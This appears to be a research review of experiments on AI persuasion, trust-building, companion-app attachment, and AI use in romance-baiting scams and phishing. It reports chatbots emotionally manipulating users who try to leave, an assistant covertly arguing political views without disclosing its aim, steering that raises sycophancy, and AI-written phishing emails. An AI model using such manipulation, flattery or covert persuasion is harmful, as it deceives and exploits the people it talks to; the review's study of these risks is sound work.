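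The researchers never tested the agent with one part removed, so their results can't show how much any single part contributed. The persona probably doesn't explain the agent's lead, because the human partners had similar personas and the same general instructions, though it may have raised trust in both. People can also remember earlier conversations, pause before replying and message first without any software, so most of these parts probably helped the agent match humans rather than surpass them.

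Testing four parts of the agent together would take relatively few people, because every participant would count towards all four comparisons. Switching each part on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the agent. With eight people per version, or 128 in total, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting any one part that raised trust by half a standard deviation, provided that the parts worked independently of one another.

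### Delays, typos and check-ins

Some evidence about human-like timing comes from other chatbots. *Beyond Words* (2025) cites experiments in which chatbots that paused before replying seemed more human than those that answered almost instantly, even though participants knew they were dealing with a machine. It also cites research in which varied response times made people more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice.

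Adding typos looks less useful. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) cites a study in which a person secretly operated the chatbot, and participants rated it as less human when its replies contained typos. This result may not apply to people who believe their partner is human, since they may attribute typos to haste. Human-like pacing can also make a persuader less effective. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and message length, it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters.

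Most messages that a chatbot sends unprompted seem to go unanswered, at least for a while. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), users answered 22.4% of a companion chatbot's 428 unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of its replies. Someone who has just written probably still has their phone in hand, so the gap doesn't show that the unprompted messages were unwelcome. Gressel and colleagues don't report how often participants answered their agent's check-ins.

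### Size, training, prompts and personal details

In the largest set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each design change added to the shift in people's opinions.

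| Change to the persuader | Added effect on attitudes (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first round of training | 1.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
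| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power that went into its first round of training. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of that figure, so a hundredfold increase would add

1.59 × log₁₀(100) ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

That is slightly less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size. OpenAI trained the newer version differently after the first round of training, but outsiders can't see how. Across commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

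They also trained models specifically to persuade. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but it made no significant difference. The other used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which is at least as much as the older GPT-4o achieved. So someone without access to the largest models could still build a highly persuasive chatbot.

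The press statement *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) reports gains in persuasiveness of up to 51% from training and up to 27% from prompting. These are relative gains. For example, the effect was 10.60 points with the fact-based prompt, which is 27% larger than the 8.34 points with the basic one.

Some of the other prompts made the model less persuasive. One told it to use deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens without judging. This changed opinions less than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. A model may be poor at this technique, or nine minutes may be too short for it.

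In the political experiments, personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, but they had only the user's starting opinion and the reasons for it, sometimes with details such as age and party. The texting agent could refer back to days of conversation. The political experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether remembering what someone has said about their life makes a chatbot more persuasive.

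A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion.

### More facts, more errors

The fact-based prompt changed opinions more partly because the chatbot packed more claims into its messages, but those claims were less accurate. With the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the prompt lowered accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Another model with web search did most of the checking, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

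Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings. Such a chatbot would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average one they tested. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough count of the inaccurate claims in each conversation:

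22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6, compared with 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9.

A person talking to the most persuasive version would therefore meet about seven times as many false or misleading claims.

The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In later contests against debaters, some newer models were more accurate than the humans, so persuading people with facts doesn't have to mean making more errors.

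### Getting people to act

In the petition experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Signing rose by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The second experiment compared eight prompts, with about 1,000 people for each. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight. Getting people to plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies added 23.7. With groups of this size, differences under about four points could easily be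 due to chance, so mixing strategies was clearly better than giving facts but not clearly better than planning.

Across the eight prompts, how much people felt they had learned correlated with how far their opinions moved (0.85), but not with how many signed (−0.16).

The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight prompts in the second. With only eight prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link could still exist. The difference in who responded is perhaps more informative. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among people who already did. People who already agree have little to learn from more facts but may still need prompting to act.

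Facts can lead people to act when they are about the action itself, as when Claude, in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, explained what a donation would achieve. A donor has to decide whether the money will do any good, but a person who installs an app for a friend may need no argument at all, and in that respect is more like the people who already supported the petition. Romance-baiting also relies on growing commitments, with victims making larger and larger deposits.

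### Warmth, competence and empathy

A chatbot's warmth and competence have different effects on how people see it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students, each put 18 queries to versions of Gemini 2.0. For half of the participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the rest, they did the same with cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Participants rated each version on scales from 1 to 7.

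| Gain from minimal to maximal | Trust | Closeness | Seeming human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | 0.41 | Not significant |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | Not significant | 0.27 | 0.49 |

Competence increased trust by far the most, while warmth increased closeness the most. But 1.97 points of the 2.31-point gain in trust came from raising competence from minimal to medium. Ordinary chatbots are already competent, so a developer couldn't expect a similar gain from improving one.

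The subject of the conversation also affected how close people felt to the chatbot. In the warmth and competence group, people who talked about relationships or healthy living rated their closeness at 2.51, compared with 1.68 for those who talked about biology or history. That gap is about as large as the effect of warmth. The subject made no significant difference to trust.

Everyone in this experiment knew the chatbot was an AI, and it never asked them for anything. Their trust also seems to have been mostly about whether the answers were reliable. The texting agent had its clearest lead on emotional trust, so warmth may have mattered more in its case than this experiment suggests.

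Warmth can also make an argument less effective. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers in a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts. The neutral version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding praise and emojis weakened the effect, and so did adding analogies from the participant's own work or hobbies, but combining the two restored it. These differences in style didn't detectably change people's decisions. In every group, most of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.

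Emojis and stock compliments are a superficial form of warmth, and people may find them insincere. The result doesn't show that a week of interested questions would put anyone off.

### When the user says goodbye

A chatbot's attention can turn into pressure when the user wants to leave. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion chatbots said the chatbots ended every reply with follow-up questions. When one user left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear all about it that night.

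De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did, so companion apps don't have to behave this way. The abstract gives 37% as the share of all 1,200 goodbyes, but that figure excludes Flourish, and the share with Flourish included is 31% (374 of 1,200).

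The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye when told to, and received either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to quit such an app or criticise it to others.

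| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Would quit | Would criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
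| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

The hint, which plays on the fear of missing out, kept people longest and provoked no measurable backlash, although readers found it more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. Begging was among the least effective ways to keep people and one of the most likely to make them want to quit. This pattern is worrying because a company watching for complaints would have little reason to remove the most effective tactic.

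De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14-fold, which is correct for the number of messages, but the baseline was close to zero. The hint added three to four messages and 82 seconds. Some of that is ordinary conversation, since anyone told that a friend has one more thing to say will ask what it is. The ordinary farewell used for comparison wished people a peaceful day and gave them nothing to answer. A friendly question without any pressure would have been a fairer comparison.

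In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where participants kept writing after a manipulative reply, they said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they gave a polite or softened reply. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. Ratings collected afterwards linked the longer stays to curiosity and the extra messages to anger. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because participants felt little obligation to a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier.

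In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond. The test was not repeated with begging, the tactic most likely to become more effective as people grow attached.

The texting agent was supposed to leave people alone once they said goodbye, so pressure when they tried to leave probably doesn't explain why they trusted it.

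### Different features for different outcomes

Facts probably explain little of the texting agent's success, since it wrote only a sentence or two at a time, mostly about friendship and daily life, and had no policy to argue for. Its attention to participants may explain more. They praised its listening, and the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues connects warmth and personal subjects with closeness. But closeness doesn't necessarily make people do what a chatbot asks, so it doesn't explain the result of the app request.

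A chatbot may not need to be trusted to persuade. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with chatbots that differed in tone. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to give more. However, people who trusted their chatbot more were also more likely to donate. Both can be true if a gloomy message lowers trust but makes the need seem more urgent. The evidence that people gave more after talking to pessimistic chatbots is tentative, because the chatbots' personalities had no clear overall effect on donations.

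These comparisons are between studies that used different models, people and requests. None of the experiments varied facts, attention and emotional pressure together and then measured opinions, trust and actions in the same people. Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was over four weeks, but they studied attachment rather than whether people complied with a request. Until someone runs such an experiment, a safety test that measures only opinion change could miss a chatbot that is unusually good at getting people to hand over money.

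## What happens when the conversations go on for weeks?

Weeks of conversation make some people more attached to chatbots and more willing to confide in them, but there is little evidence that a chatbot's influence on opinions grows over time. Almost no studies have tested whether people also become more willing to do what a chatbot asks. In most studies of this length, participants knew they were talking to an AI, and no human persuader was included for comparison. These studies can show how bonds and influence develop, but not whether a person would have done better.

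### Adjusting warmth by degrees

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a personal bond, much as a drug trial varies the dose. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. While such a model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. From thousands of paired replies, one warm and one distant, the researchers worked out a further list, called a steering vector, that pushes the model towards warmth. Their software added a multiple of this vector at one of the model's middle layers:

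steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector.

At λ = 1, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have lived experiences and gradually revealed more about itself. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The trial also used settings of −0.5 and 0.5. A written prompt would have been simpler, but users can undo a prompt by asking the chatbot to talk differently. In simulated tests, such requests shifted the style of prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the style of strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points.

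The steering changed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects of relationship-seeking may therefore come from flattery.

Each participant talked to one version of the model for four weeks. Half, chosen at random, discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated British policy. Half of the participants had a model with memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey about a month later.

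### Liking fades, but attachment doesn't

The table shows differences in points on 0 to 100 scales. The first column of results compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| What participants reported | Warm compared with cold | Personal topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | 7.40 | Not significant |
| The AI was likeable | 5.44 | 2.08 |
| The AI was helpful | Not significant | −4.34 |
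| Feeling understood | 10.34 | 3.52 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.71 | 8.61 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.47 | 6.66 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | 5.83 | 7.50 |

The 5.83 and 7.50 points in the last row are differences between groups at the end of the month, adjusted for people's answers at the start. They don't measure how much anyone's interest in AI companionship grew. Some of the 5.83-point difference may come from cold models reducing people's interest.

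People who had only one conversation showed no significant effect on this question a month later. Repeated contact may explain why they differed from the four-week group, but so may recent contact, because the four-week group answered on their last day with the AI and the other group answered after a month without it.

Participants gradually tired of the warm models and took more to the cold ones. The warm models' lead on engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. As a measure of attachment, participants also rated each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. People with warm models were about 6 points sadder, and sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

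The rise in sadness is weaker evidence than it looks because it came mainly in the final week, when "finished this week" meant finished for good. Participants were in effect answering a different question, and they were also losing a paid daily routine. Their feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm models.

The comparison between topics gives better evidence of an effect that builds up over time. The personal group's lead on reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and its lead on comfort with sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 to 9.3. The reliance score includes a question about whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice. But a conversation about someone's marriage gives them more to act on than a debate about rail fares, so the growing lead on reliance need not mean that people were becoming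 more inclined to do what the AI said.

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour by letting participants choose, at the end, whether to finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. 44% said goodbye. Kirk and colleagues describe this as twice as likely as after a single conversation, but only the odds doubled. That implies a rate of about 28% after a single conversation, so people were roughly 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye. Some of them may only have been polite. Goodbyes were also common with the coldest model, and about 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards.

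A month of conversation brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

### Why moderate warmth worked best

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. They suggest that people enjoy some friendliness from a machine but recoil when it displays strong emotion or claims to have life experiences. A loss of coherence is a less likely explanation, because a separate test with 297 people found that the model stayed about as coherent at the strongest setting used in the trial.

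This explanation depends on people knowing that the partner is a machine. If a chatbot describes a childhood memory, people who know it is a chatbot can tell that the claim is false, but people who think it is human would find the remark ordinary. A disguised chatbot might therefore get more personal before it puts anyone off. But people can find a new human acquaintance too intense as well, and no experiment has compared the two cases.

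Ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the most effective setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model set to λ = 0.28.

### The first week may be different

People seem to grow close to a chatbot quickly at first. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Reported closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness.

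The timing of the measurements may explain why this seems to conflict with the declining sense of being understood in the four-week trial. Kirk and colleagues first asked about understanding at the end of the first week, after five conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped at that point. A bond that strengthens for about a week and then weakens would fit both results. If that is the usual course, the seven-day texting study measured trust near its peak. But the two trials used different models and questions, so this is only a possibility.

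Neither team found that memory did much to deepen the bond. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness grew just as fast when the chatbot forgot everything overnight. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory didn't affect how engaging or likeable they found it. Memory did make the model seem slightly more like a friend than a tool.

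### Three weeks with Replika

Chatting with a companion app every day did not noticeably change most people's social lives in Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

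Most people also stopped using the chatbot once nobody was paying them to use it. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of 65 people (22%) said they had kept using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) for the word games. Wordle is a demanding comparison because millions of people play it out of habit, but three weeks of daily chat still didn't create a lasting attachment in the typical participant.

Two limitations weaken these null results. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, for safety, which may have kept the conversations shallow.

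The averages may also hide a more susceptible minority. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more (0.52). But the second correlation was also present among people rating word games (0.33), so some of it probably reflects a general tendency to give high ratings.

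People who seek out a companion chatbot are more likely to keep using one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. About a year later, it reached 439 of them again, and 331 still used chatbots. Even if everyone who didn't reply had stopped, 28% of the original group would still have been using them.

### A month of ChatGPT

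In a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

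| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose a chatbot, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The trial had no group without AI, but the impersonal group serves a similar purpose. Its members used ChatGPT just as regularly, and their preferences hardly changed. So talking about personal matters, rather than getting used to a chatbot, seems to change whom people want to confide in.

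However, differences between the groups at the start raise a doubt about the results. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, yet 31.6% of the personal group already favoured a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time. Dropout is a likely cause, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their problems had a good reason to leave the personal group, so those who stayed may have been those most likely to warm to it. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, but this would not fully remove the problem.

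Their shorter experiments, which did include human partners, suggest that preferences can also shift toward humans. After five minutes of talking about an emotional experience, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of people who had talked to a human stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but most of the gap came from a change in the human group. By their counts, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% in that group, and rose only from about 68% to 70.1% in the AI group. People who talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again, perhaps because they found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected.

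### Do opinions keep moving?

The longest test of whether persuasion accumulates found almost no effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a ChatGPT-like assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. The assistant behaved normally for four weeks. For the next eight, it argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and without disclosing its aim. Other users had an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation with a different chatbot at the end.

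The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend.

One reason is that the assistant rarely found an opening. Four in ten of its users never saw it mention basic income at all. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the assistant influenced only those people, its average effect on them was

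0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

These results count against the idea that a familiar assistant can change minds through occasional asides, but they are weaker evidence about determined persuasion by a trusted partner. The asides were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People also used the assistant as a tool for planning trips and looking things up, not as a friend. Users who trusted it more moved slightly further (0.060 compared with 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Because a separate chatbot held the open conversation, the experiment didn't test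 whether people are easier to persuade openly once they know the persuader.

Repeated open persuasion could in principle add up, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on policy opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, which is a loss of about 16% a week. If a new conversation each week worked as well as the first, four of them would leave a total effect of

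0.168 × (1 + 0.84 + 0.71 + 0.60) ≈ 0.53 standard deviations.

That is probably too high, since people would already have heard the best arguments by the second week. The real total depends on how quickly new conversations become less persuasive.

For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults hold one conversation a week for four weeks. Each participant kept the same model and the same topic throughout (climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation). After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of giving it to a related charity. The paper describes the dataset but does not report how the answers changed from week to week, so it is not yet known whether opinions kept moving,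 levelled off or went back.

The data are public, but even a full analysis would only partly answer the main question. The study had no control group and no human persuader. The models were told to point out fallacies and stay on the subject, which is closer to criticism than to persuasion. Also, someone who reports a moderate change every week may be moving steadily in one direction or going back and forth.

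### Do people comply more after weeks of contact?

No published study seems to have measured whether people become more willing to grant a chatbot's request over weeks of friendly contact. Even the seven-day texting study included only one request, at the end. To find out, researchers would have to make the same request at different, randomly chosen times, such as the first, seventh and twenty-eighth days.

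The nearest evidence comes from advice and coaching. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants reported being slightly more willing to take the chatbot's advice with each of the five sessions. However, the advice was about their own relationships, and the chatbot had nothing to gain from their following it. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested chatbots that spent up to six weeks encouraging people to exercise. An empathetic version tended to do better than a plain one on step counts and on people's intention to follow its suggestions, but 18 participants did not complete all six weeks. People who sign up for exercise coaching also presumably want to exercise, whereas a fraudster has to get victims to act against their own interests.

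Velez and colleagues found a small effect on opinions, but we can't infer from it how weeks of conversation affect people's actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, effects on opinions did not predict effects on actions. A partner that hardly changes someone's views over two months might still get them to agree to a favour.

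## How much does a simulated scam tell us about real fraud?

The seven-day texting study makes it plausible that a chatbot could build the trust needed for a romance-baiting scam, but it can't show how much more money people would lose. In the study, 46% of participants installed an app for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Inferring larger losses from that gap means assuming it would persist with savings at stake, over months, among strangers whom scammers have selected, and when the AI is compared with workers who do this all day. Phishing experiments have tested a few of those assumptions on real people. Simulations in which a second model plays the victim tell us more about how the scammer behaves than about how a victim would respond.

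### From an app to a victim's savings

Each difference between the study and a real scam could distort the share of people who comply with the AI, the AI's lead over humans, or both.

Installing a free app takes a minute, so 46% is almost certainly higher than the share who would hand over their savings. Gressel and colleagues say the rate reflects "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". The request does resemble a step in real fraud, where scammers persuade victims to install fake investment platforms. It is harder to guess how higher stakes would affect the AI's lead. People may need more trust before they risk their savings, which would favour the more trusted partner. Or they may ask someone else about any large payment, whoever suggested it.

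In real scams, one person usually wins the victim's trust and another takes the money. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, and 127 described a systematic handover to senior staff. In the simulated scam, the same partner built the trust and made the request. The AI might lose some of its advantage in a handover if the victim noticed a change in manner.

Real scams also last for weeks or months, which gives victims more chances to give in. One victim told the researchers about a long period of refusing to invest. The scammer praised this caution, suggested that the victim help manage his account instead, and talked about their future together until the victim gave way. The texting study included only one request, so it may understate how many people would eventually comply. But a longer conversation also gives an agent more time to make mistakes, and scammers sometimes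 make video calls, which the study banned. Gressel and colleagues accept that they can't say whether the agent would stay consistent for months, but argue that it may only need to build enough trust for a handover.

Participants had also agreed not to discuss the study with anyone until it was over. A real victim might mention a new online friend to a sceptical relative, although scammers also try to isolate their victims.

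The 46% is a share of people who had agreed to chat every day for a small payment and were still talking after a week. Most strangers who get a "wrong number" text presumably never reply, so the real rate would be far lower as a share of everyone contacted. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test how well the agent would hold people's attention at the start, when many targets drop out. Some participants may also have thought the app request was one of the study's tasks, since both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team.

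Gressel and colleagues think their study understates the danger because its participants came from a university and are probably better with technology than typical victims. Scammers' selection of targets is a stronger reason to think so. They drop people who seem poor or wary and concentrate on those who seem lonely and reply readily, so compliance among the remaining targets could be well above that of ordinary volunteers. But selection would help a human scammer as well as an AI, so it doesn't imply a larger lead for the AI.

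Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that practised scammers might do better than the briefly trained university staff they used, which is the main reason to think the study overstates the AI's lead. But many real scam workers are not experts either. Insiders described new recruits copying and pasting from scripts, and workers often handle dozens of conversations at once under threat of punishment, which may make them less attentive than a university employee. Many also already write with a chatbot's help, so replacing them with software might change less than the study suggests.

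### A worked example

A scam's takings can be written as a product:

takings = people contacted × share who reply × share of those who come to trust the scammer × share of those who comply × average loss.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A human crew contacts 100,000 people. Of these, 2% reply and keep talking, 30% of those come to trust the scammer, and 10% of those who trust the scammer invest, losing $20,000 each on average. The crew takes

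100,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 × $20,000 = $1.2 million from 60 victims.

Suppose an AI raises the share of people who comply from 10% to 25%, a 2.5-fold increase like the one in the texting study. Each row of the table is based on a different assumption about everything else.

| Invented case | Victims | Takings | Compared with the human crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rises 2.5-fold and nothing else changes | 150 | $3.0 million | 2.5 times |
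| Compliance rises 2.5-fold, but half as many people reply | 75 | $1.5 million | 1.25 times |
| Compliance rises 2.5-fold, but the 90 extra victims lose only $4,000 each | 150 | $1.56 million | 1.3 times |
| Compliance rises 2.5-fold, but senior staff can handle only 100 victims | 100 | $2.0 million | 1.7 times |
| Compliance stays at 10%, but the AI contacts ten times as many people | 600 | $12 million | 10 times |

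Takings rise 2.5-fold only in the first row. The third row is quite likely in practice, because people who can be won over only by the more persuasive partner may be more hesitant, and so may stop after a small deposit. In the last row, takings rise tenfold even though the AI is no more persuasive than a person.

The texting study provides evidence about only one part of this product, because it didn't measure how many strangers would reply or how much they would lose. Its compliance rates are shares of everyone who finished the week, including people who never trusted their partner, so they correspond to the trust share multiplied by the compliance share, which for the human crew is 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%. Raising the trust share because the AI earned higher trust scores, and then also raising compliance 2.5-fold, would count the same advantage twice. The 2.5-fold figure is itself uncertain, because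 it probably comes from ten people complying with the AI and four with the human.

### Phishing emails sent to real people

Phishing is fraud that uses messages imitating a trustworthy sender, usually to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. It involves no long relationship, but researchers can test it on people who don't know they are being tested.

In the earliest of these comparisons, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed using expert rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers who were expecting targeted marketing. The click rate was 54% both for emails written by an AI and for those written by human experts, compared with 12%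 in a group that received an ordinary phishing email.

With about 25 people per group, the tie is very imprecise. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 28 points in the humans' favour to about 27 in the AI's. The two sides also did different jobs, since the AI looked up each recipient online and wrote a personal email, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. If the experts had researched each person, they might have done better, though it would have taken them about half an hour per email.

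A much larger test used no volunteers. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with the security team of an American university, which regularly sends staff fake phishing emails as training. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions, and 9,129 employees each received one of the six. The emails seemed to come from inside the university and bypassed its spam filters.

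| Supposed sender and subject | Clicked: human-written | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: human-written | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| University, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Unknown colleague, offering a job | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

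Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as significant, but their t-value of 1.84 gives a p-value of about 0.07. GPT-4 clearly did better only with the eclipse email, and since each writer had only one email per subject, that result may reflect a single well-judged text. The supposed sender and the subject mattered far more than who wrote the email. About ten times as many people entered data when the email appeared to come from their supervisor as when it appeared to come from an unknown colleague. That fits how romance-baiting works, since scammers spend weeks becoming someone the victim knows.

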